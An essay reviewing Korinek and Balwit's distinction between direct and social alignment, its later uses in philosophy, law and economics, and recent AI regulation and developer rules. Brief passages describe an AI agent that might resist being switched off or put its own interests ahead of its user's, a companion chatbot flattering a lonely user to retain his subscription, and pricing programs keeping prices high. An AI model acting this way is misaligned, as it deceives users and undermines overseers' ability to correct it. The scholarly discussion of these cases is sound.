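Korinek and Balwit trace social misalignment to two sources. An operator may break an existing norm, or a new AI capability may cause harm that no norm covers. Surveillance is their example of the second. When police needed many officers to follow one suspect, cost alone prevented mass surveillance, so a law against it would have been redundant. AI removed that cost and made such a law necessary.

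People need to know what an AI system does before they can apply or write norms for it. Korinek and Balwit propose AI impact assessments modelled on the environmental studies that governments require before building a highway or an airport. They would consider making the assessments compulsory for systems that a government runs or funds, and for private systems with broad effects on society. Other companies could carry them out voluntarily.

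Informal norms can work without any law. Employees, customers and shareholders can press a company to stop doing something they find unethical, and AI developers can refuse to build certain systems. But this pressure affects a corporation only through the people in it, so Korinek and Balwit think formal rules are indispensable.

Prohibitions suit uses that society wants to stop altogether, and Korinek and Balwit mention the campaign to ban weapons that kill without human oversight. Mandates can set minimum standards, for instance for safety, and legal rights let injured people sue. Taxes suit activities that society wants less of, and subsidies suit those it wants more of. Tracking people online, for example, intrudes on their privacy but has some uses, so a tax or a fee might reduce it to a better level. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a later paper by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), assesses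 proposals to tax robots, computing power and tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

A ban requires only a judgement that the activity is not worth having, whereas a tax requires an estimate of the harm per unit, which is hard to make for something like political polarization.

### Rules for operators and rules for AI systems

Until recently, Korinek and Balwit write, society imposed its norms only on operators, who had to make their systems comply. They call this social alignment by extension. For example, a civilian may not kill, so he may not program a robot to kill either. This is enough if the operator fully respects society's norms and the system does exactly what the operator wants. Since both conditions often fail, Korinek and Balwit propose adding norms that apply directly to the AI system.

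Direct norms restrain unscrupulous operators and guide inexperienced ones, and they also make violations easier to detect. Korinek and Balwit compare a lending algorithm with the loan officers it replaced. It was hard to prove that an individual officer was biased, but an auditor can submit thousands of invented applications to a program and compare the results. Korinek and Balwit expect direct norms to matter more as AI systems make more of the decisions people used to make, and they mention the AI Control Council as a body that could further these aims.

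A program cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so some person or company must still build the norm into it and answer for any failure.

Korinek and Balwit suggest that such norms may help with all three steps of direct alignment. The norms help most clearly with identifying the goal, because they tell an inexperienced developer what to aim for. Conveying and implementing a norm is as difficult as doing so for any other goal. If a lender can't get her program to follow her own instructions, she can't rely on it to follow the law either. In that case, a rule will protect applicants only if it keeps the program out of use until it passes a test.

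## 2022 to 2026: who used the distinction, and what law and developers did

Four months after Korinek and Balwit posted their essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked almost the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with AI safety researchers. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), Miller complained that these researchers usually picture an AI system serving either one user or all of humanity, when many real systems serve groups in between. A household robot, for example, might work for two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it can't satisfy all of them.

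One reader recommended *Aligned with Whom?* as a possible answer, and asked whether "sentient alignment" should join direct and social alignment so that animals would count too. The essay is of limited help with the household. The family's quarrel would be a problem of social alignment in a small group, but the robot would get no guidance from the partial ordering where the family disagrees. Animals could count under Korinek and Balwit's original definition if society included them among those whose welfare matters, but under the partial ordering a hen's suffering counts only if people care about it.

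Another reader defended the usual focus on a single user, arguing that the main difficulty is getting a powerful system to serve anyone at all, and that extending it to a group would then be comparatively easy. Miller replied that no system can act on the collective interest of a group that doesn't have one, and feared that whoever controlled the training would end up controlling everyone else. They were discussing different problems. Engineering that makes a system follow one person's goal should also help it follow a goal that a group has agreed on, but it won't produce the agreement.

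### Citations in philosophy, law and economics

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite the essay twice in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They list it among works that debate whether preferences are the right basis for alignment. They also cite it, along with work by Gabriel and by Critch and Krueger, as a sign that researchers increasingly see the flaws in adding up many people's preferences. They would rather hold each AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

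Korinek and Balwit only partly agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They doubt that a person's choices always fit a utility function, a problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest partial orderings as one way to address. But in Korinek and Balwit's scheme, agreed preferences still decide whether a system is socially aligned, so a system that slightly benefits nearly everyone and badly hurts a few can qualify. A standard negotiated with those few might forbid the system. But people might never settle on a standard, because requiring everyone's consent would again give each person a veto. Negotiating standards works better than unanimous voting only if people agree more readily on what a good assistant or a fair lender does than on particular outcomes.

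The legal scholar Noam Kolt made less use of the essay. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law and economics of delegation to AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It cites Korinek and Balwit in a footnote to support the remark that aligning one system with one person might not be enough. The argument about third parties that follows is Kolt's own. An AI agent told to run an online shop might serve its owner faithfully while charging some customers unfairly high prices or stocking goods that do great environmental damage. The footnote also appears in the final version, published in the *Notre Dame Law Review* (Kolt, 2026).

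Kolt's footnote describes direct alignment as alignment with the agent's "user or operator". This is broader than the original definition, since somebody who types a request into a chatbot does little to create, run or control it. The difference matters when, in a case Kolt raises, one company supplies both the buyer's and the seller's bargaining agents. Under direct alignment, both agents serve the company if it is the operator, but if the customers are the operators, each agent serves its own customer and opposes the other. For some such conflicts, trust law requires a trustee to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. Agency law also allows an agent to proceed if every principal consents, but Kolt thinks this is hopeless for a product with millions of users.

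Among economists, the clearest later use of the distinction is Korinek's own, in his 2026 slides. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of AI in markets, starts from the comparison with incomplete contracts that Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell had drawn earlier. It also contains better evidence for Korinek and Balwit's point than the invented stories in their own essay. In experiments, independent pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and economists have found signs of the same behavior at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Such a program may do just what the seller wants while motorists pay higher prices.

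Hadfield and Koh also warn of a race to the bottom when people can choose how hard their AI agents bargain. As an invented example, suppose two companies send agents to divide a gain of 10 million dollars. Two soft bargainers split it evenly. A hard bargainer takes 8 million from a soft one. Two hard bargainers reach a deal only three times in five, so each company averages 3 million. Each company therefore does better with a hard bargainer, getting 8 million rather than 5 against a soft one and 3 million rather than 2 against a hard one. Both choose hard bargainers, and together they average 6 million instead of 10. Each agent is perfectly aligned with its own company, and better engineering would not recover the lost 4 million.

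Poor direct alignment can even help other people. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI shopping agents misjudge what their owners want. These mistakes change demand in a way that leads sellers to lower their prices, and consumers can be better off even after accounting for the bad purchases.

### Splitting up the operator

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" as a simplification, and they concede in a footnote that different parties might carry out the operator's tasks, which would complicate matters. This division is now normal for commercial chatbots. One company trains the model, another may build a product on it, and a member of the public uses the product.

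Iason Gabriel and his colleague Geoff Keeling deal with this by naming four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They call a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. It may help a user harm other people, help a developer exploit the user, or restrict the user too much for the sake of a collective goal such as national security. Some failures, such as a breakdown that hurts the user, benefit nobody. The study presenting this scheme cites Korinek's work with Stiglitz but not *Aligned with Whom?*, so they probably developed the scheme independently.

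The additional parties make a practical difference. A companion chatbot might, for example, flatter a lonely man to keep him paying his subscription. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it is directly aligned with the company and socially misaligned, because it harms someone other than its operator. But the man is also a customer who signed up, paid and can leave, so the harm is not clearly an externality. Consumer law or a duty of loyalty would suit his case better than the taxes economists recommend for pollution. Gabriel and Keeling's scheme also has a category for a system that harms its user to benefit the public, which Korinek and Balwit would call socially aligned unless society's preferences protected the user.

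*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) uses the four-party account and focuses on the developer and the user. The developer chose every feature the user sees and can change any of them later. A chatbot that gives honest financial advice today may start to favour its maker's partners after an update. Testing today's answers would show only that the system behaves well now, not what the developer owes the user when it next revises the product.

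The four-party account is weakest in its use of the word "disproportionately", because somebody must decide how much each party's claims should weigh. Gabriel and Keeling would base that decision on principles that come out of a fair process. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, replies that a fair process settles only who decides. People who accept the process may still choose a bad measure of what they want, or be unable to check the result.

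LaCroix's scheme separates three sources of misalignment: objectives, information and principals. A system's objective may be a poor substitute for what people want, people may not know enough about the system to oversee it, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. The third source largely overlaps with Korinek and Balwit's distinction, though LaCroix does not cite them. A system can be aligned with one principal and misaligned with another, so calling it "aligned" is not very informative unless one also names the principal.

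Predictive policing shows how the three can combine. The police want less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the program learns from past arrests. Arrest records reflect where officers patrolled as well as where people broke the law. The program sends more officers to districts that were already heavily policed, the officers make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. The residents of those districts suffer most from the error and have the least access to the program, so they are the least able to correct it.

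LaCroix's main addition is information, meaning what people know about a system, which plays no part in Korinek and Balwit's definitions. LaCroix treats this knowledge as part of alignment, so a system with a perfectly specified objective can still count as misaligned if nobody can verify its behaviour. That seems to go too far, because a system that pursues the right objective has not failed people, though they may have good reason to distrust it. The claim is stronger when a trained system will depart from its objective in unfamiliar situations and the developer cannot see this in advance, but Korinek and Balwit would already call that a failure to translate the goal into actions.

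LaCroix is also more pessimistic about agreement. As more people count as principals, the only values they all share are abstractions such as justice and welfare, which are too vague to build into a machine. Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering avoids part of this objection because it needs agreement only on particular comparisons, such as human survival over extinction. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people, and offers AlphaFold as an easy case because its task is narrow and simple to state. A narrow task limits disagreement about what the program should do, but it doesn't limit what people do with the results, which could include making the pathogens that concerned Korinek in 2021.

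Jonker (2023), writing in the *Journal of Ethics*, uses "social alignment" in a different sense, to mean the effect of AI on people's ability to cooperate. The paper does not cite Korinek and Balwit. In Jonker's account, workplaces teach people to get along with strangers, a skill that democracy also needs. Suppose an AI assistant lets every employee finish a task without asking a colleague for help. The employees and their employer are happy, but the employees get less practice at working together.

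Korinek and Balwit could count that loss as an externality, but an impact assessment of one assistant would probably miss it, because the loss builds up across many products and depends on how people and institutions respond to them. Jonker also points out that people often form their goals by cooperating. A method that starts from people's existing goals will not detect any damage to how people form them.

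### Who is bound by the new rules

Korinek and Balwit thought it increasingly important to impose norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. American states have mostly continued to regulate the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, according to a November 2026 summary by the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

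These duties concern what a company discloses and who checks it. They do not set a standard for how a system treats a borrower or a job applicant. They supply some of the information that Korinek and Balwit wanted from impact assessments, mainly about severe accidents and misuse. They mostly do not cover the slow, widespread harms in the essay's examples, such as political polarization.

Congress has not created the AI Control Council that Korinek proposed in 2021. The closest federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. When the department renamed the institute in June 2025, it planned for the center to test models through voluntary agreements with developers, whereas the Council would have had powers of compulsion. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative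 Greg Casar introduced a bill that would establish a Department of Artificial Intelligence but also ban superintelligent AI. The bill has not become law, and the magazine *Reason* criticised it in November for covering systems that already exist.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to what Korinek and Balwit described. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or assess credit. Their makers must examine the training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Such a rule would apply to Ted's résumé program whether or not Ted cared about discrimination, and Ted would still be responsible for a breach. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year before the essay appeared, so the Act is weak evidence that Korinek and Balwit foresaw such rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the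 high-risk requirements.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues go further, proposing that the law place duties on AI agents themselves and that developers build agents to refuse illegal orders even from the people they serve. An agent with unlimited loyalty would make an ideal accomplice because it would have no conscience or fear of prison. Kolt explains that fines and imprisonment would not deter such an agent, because they work only on those who value money or freedom. A developer could try to make an agent value these things, but an agent with its own money to protect might put its interests ahead of its user's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

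### Rules written by the developers

The most detailed instructions for how AI systems should behave come from the companies that make them. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then the user's. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution likewise distinguishes the company, its business customers and users, though it confusingly calls only the business customers "operators". These customers may restrict what the model does for a user but may not turn it against the user's basic interests. The constitution also instructs the model to weigh externalities, in the form of harm to people outside the conversation.

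In both of Korinek and Balwit's schemes, society writes the norms, but under this arrangement a company decides which of society's interests its system should respect, and by how much. The advantage is that a company can write rules for situations no legislature has considered and revise them within weeks. Where nearly everyone agrees, for example that a chatbot should not help make biological weapons, it hardly matters who writes the rule. But on contested questions, which Korinek and Balwit left to public governance, the company that writes the rules decides privately for everyone who uses its product.

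*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models how such a document might affect users. In the model, each person's AI system settles at a weighted average of that person's values and the developer's fixed values, and people drift towards the values of the systems they use. Suppose values run from 0 to 10, and the developer's document is at 4 with a weight of one quarter. A user at 10 gets a system at 8.5, and a user at 0 gets a system at 1, so both users drift towards 4. A population's values can therefore become less varied even if its members never meet or persuade one another. The model does not measure how strong this effect is in real users. If it is large, it is an externality that would not be visible in any single conversation.

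After writing *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit both went to work for Anthropic. Balwit became chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Korinek has a research role there. Their employer now writes norms of the kind they wanted society to write, and it would have to pay some of the taxes on computing power and tokens that Korinek has assessed with Lockwood. Readers can check the logic of an argument about externalities for themselves, so Korinek and Balwit's employment matters more when they judge how far companies can be trusted to restrain themselves, or how heavy a tax on AI should be.
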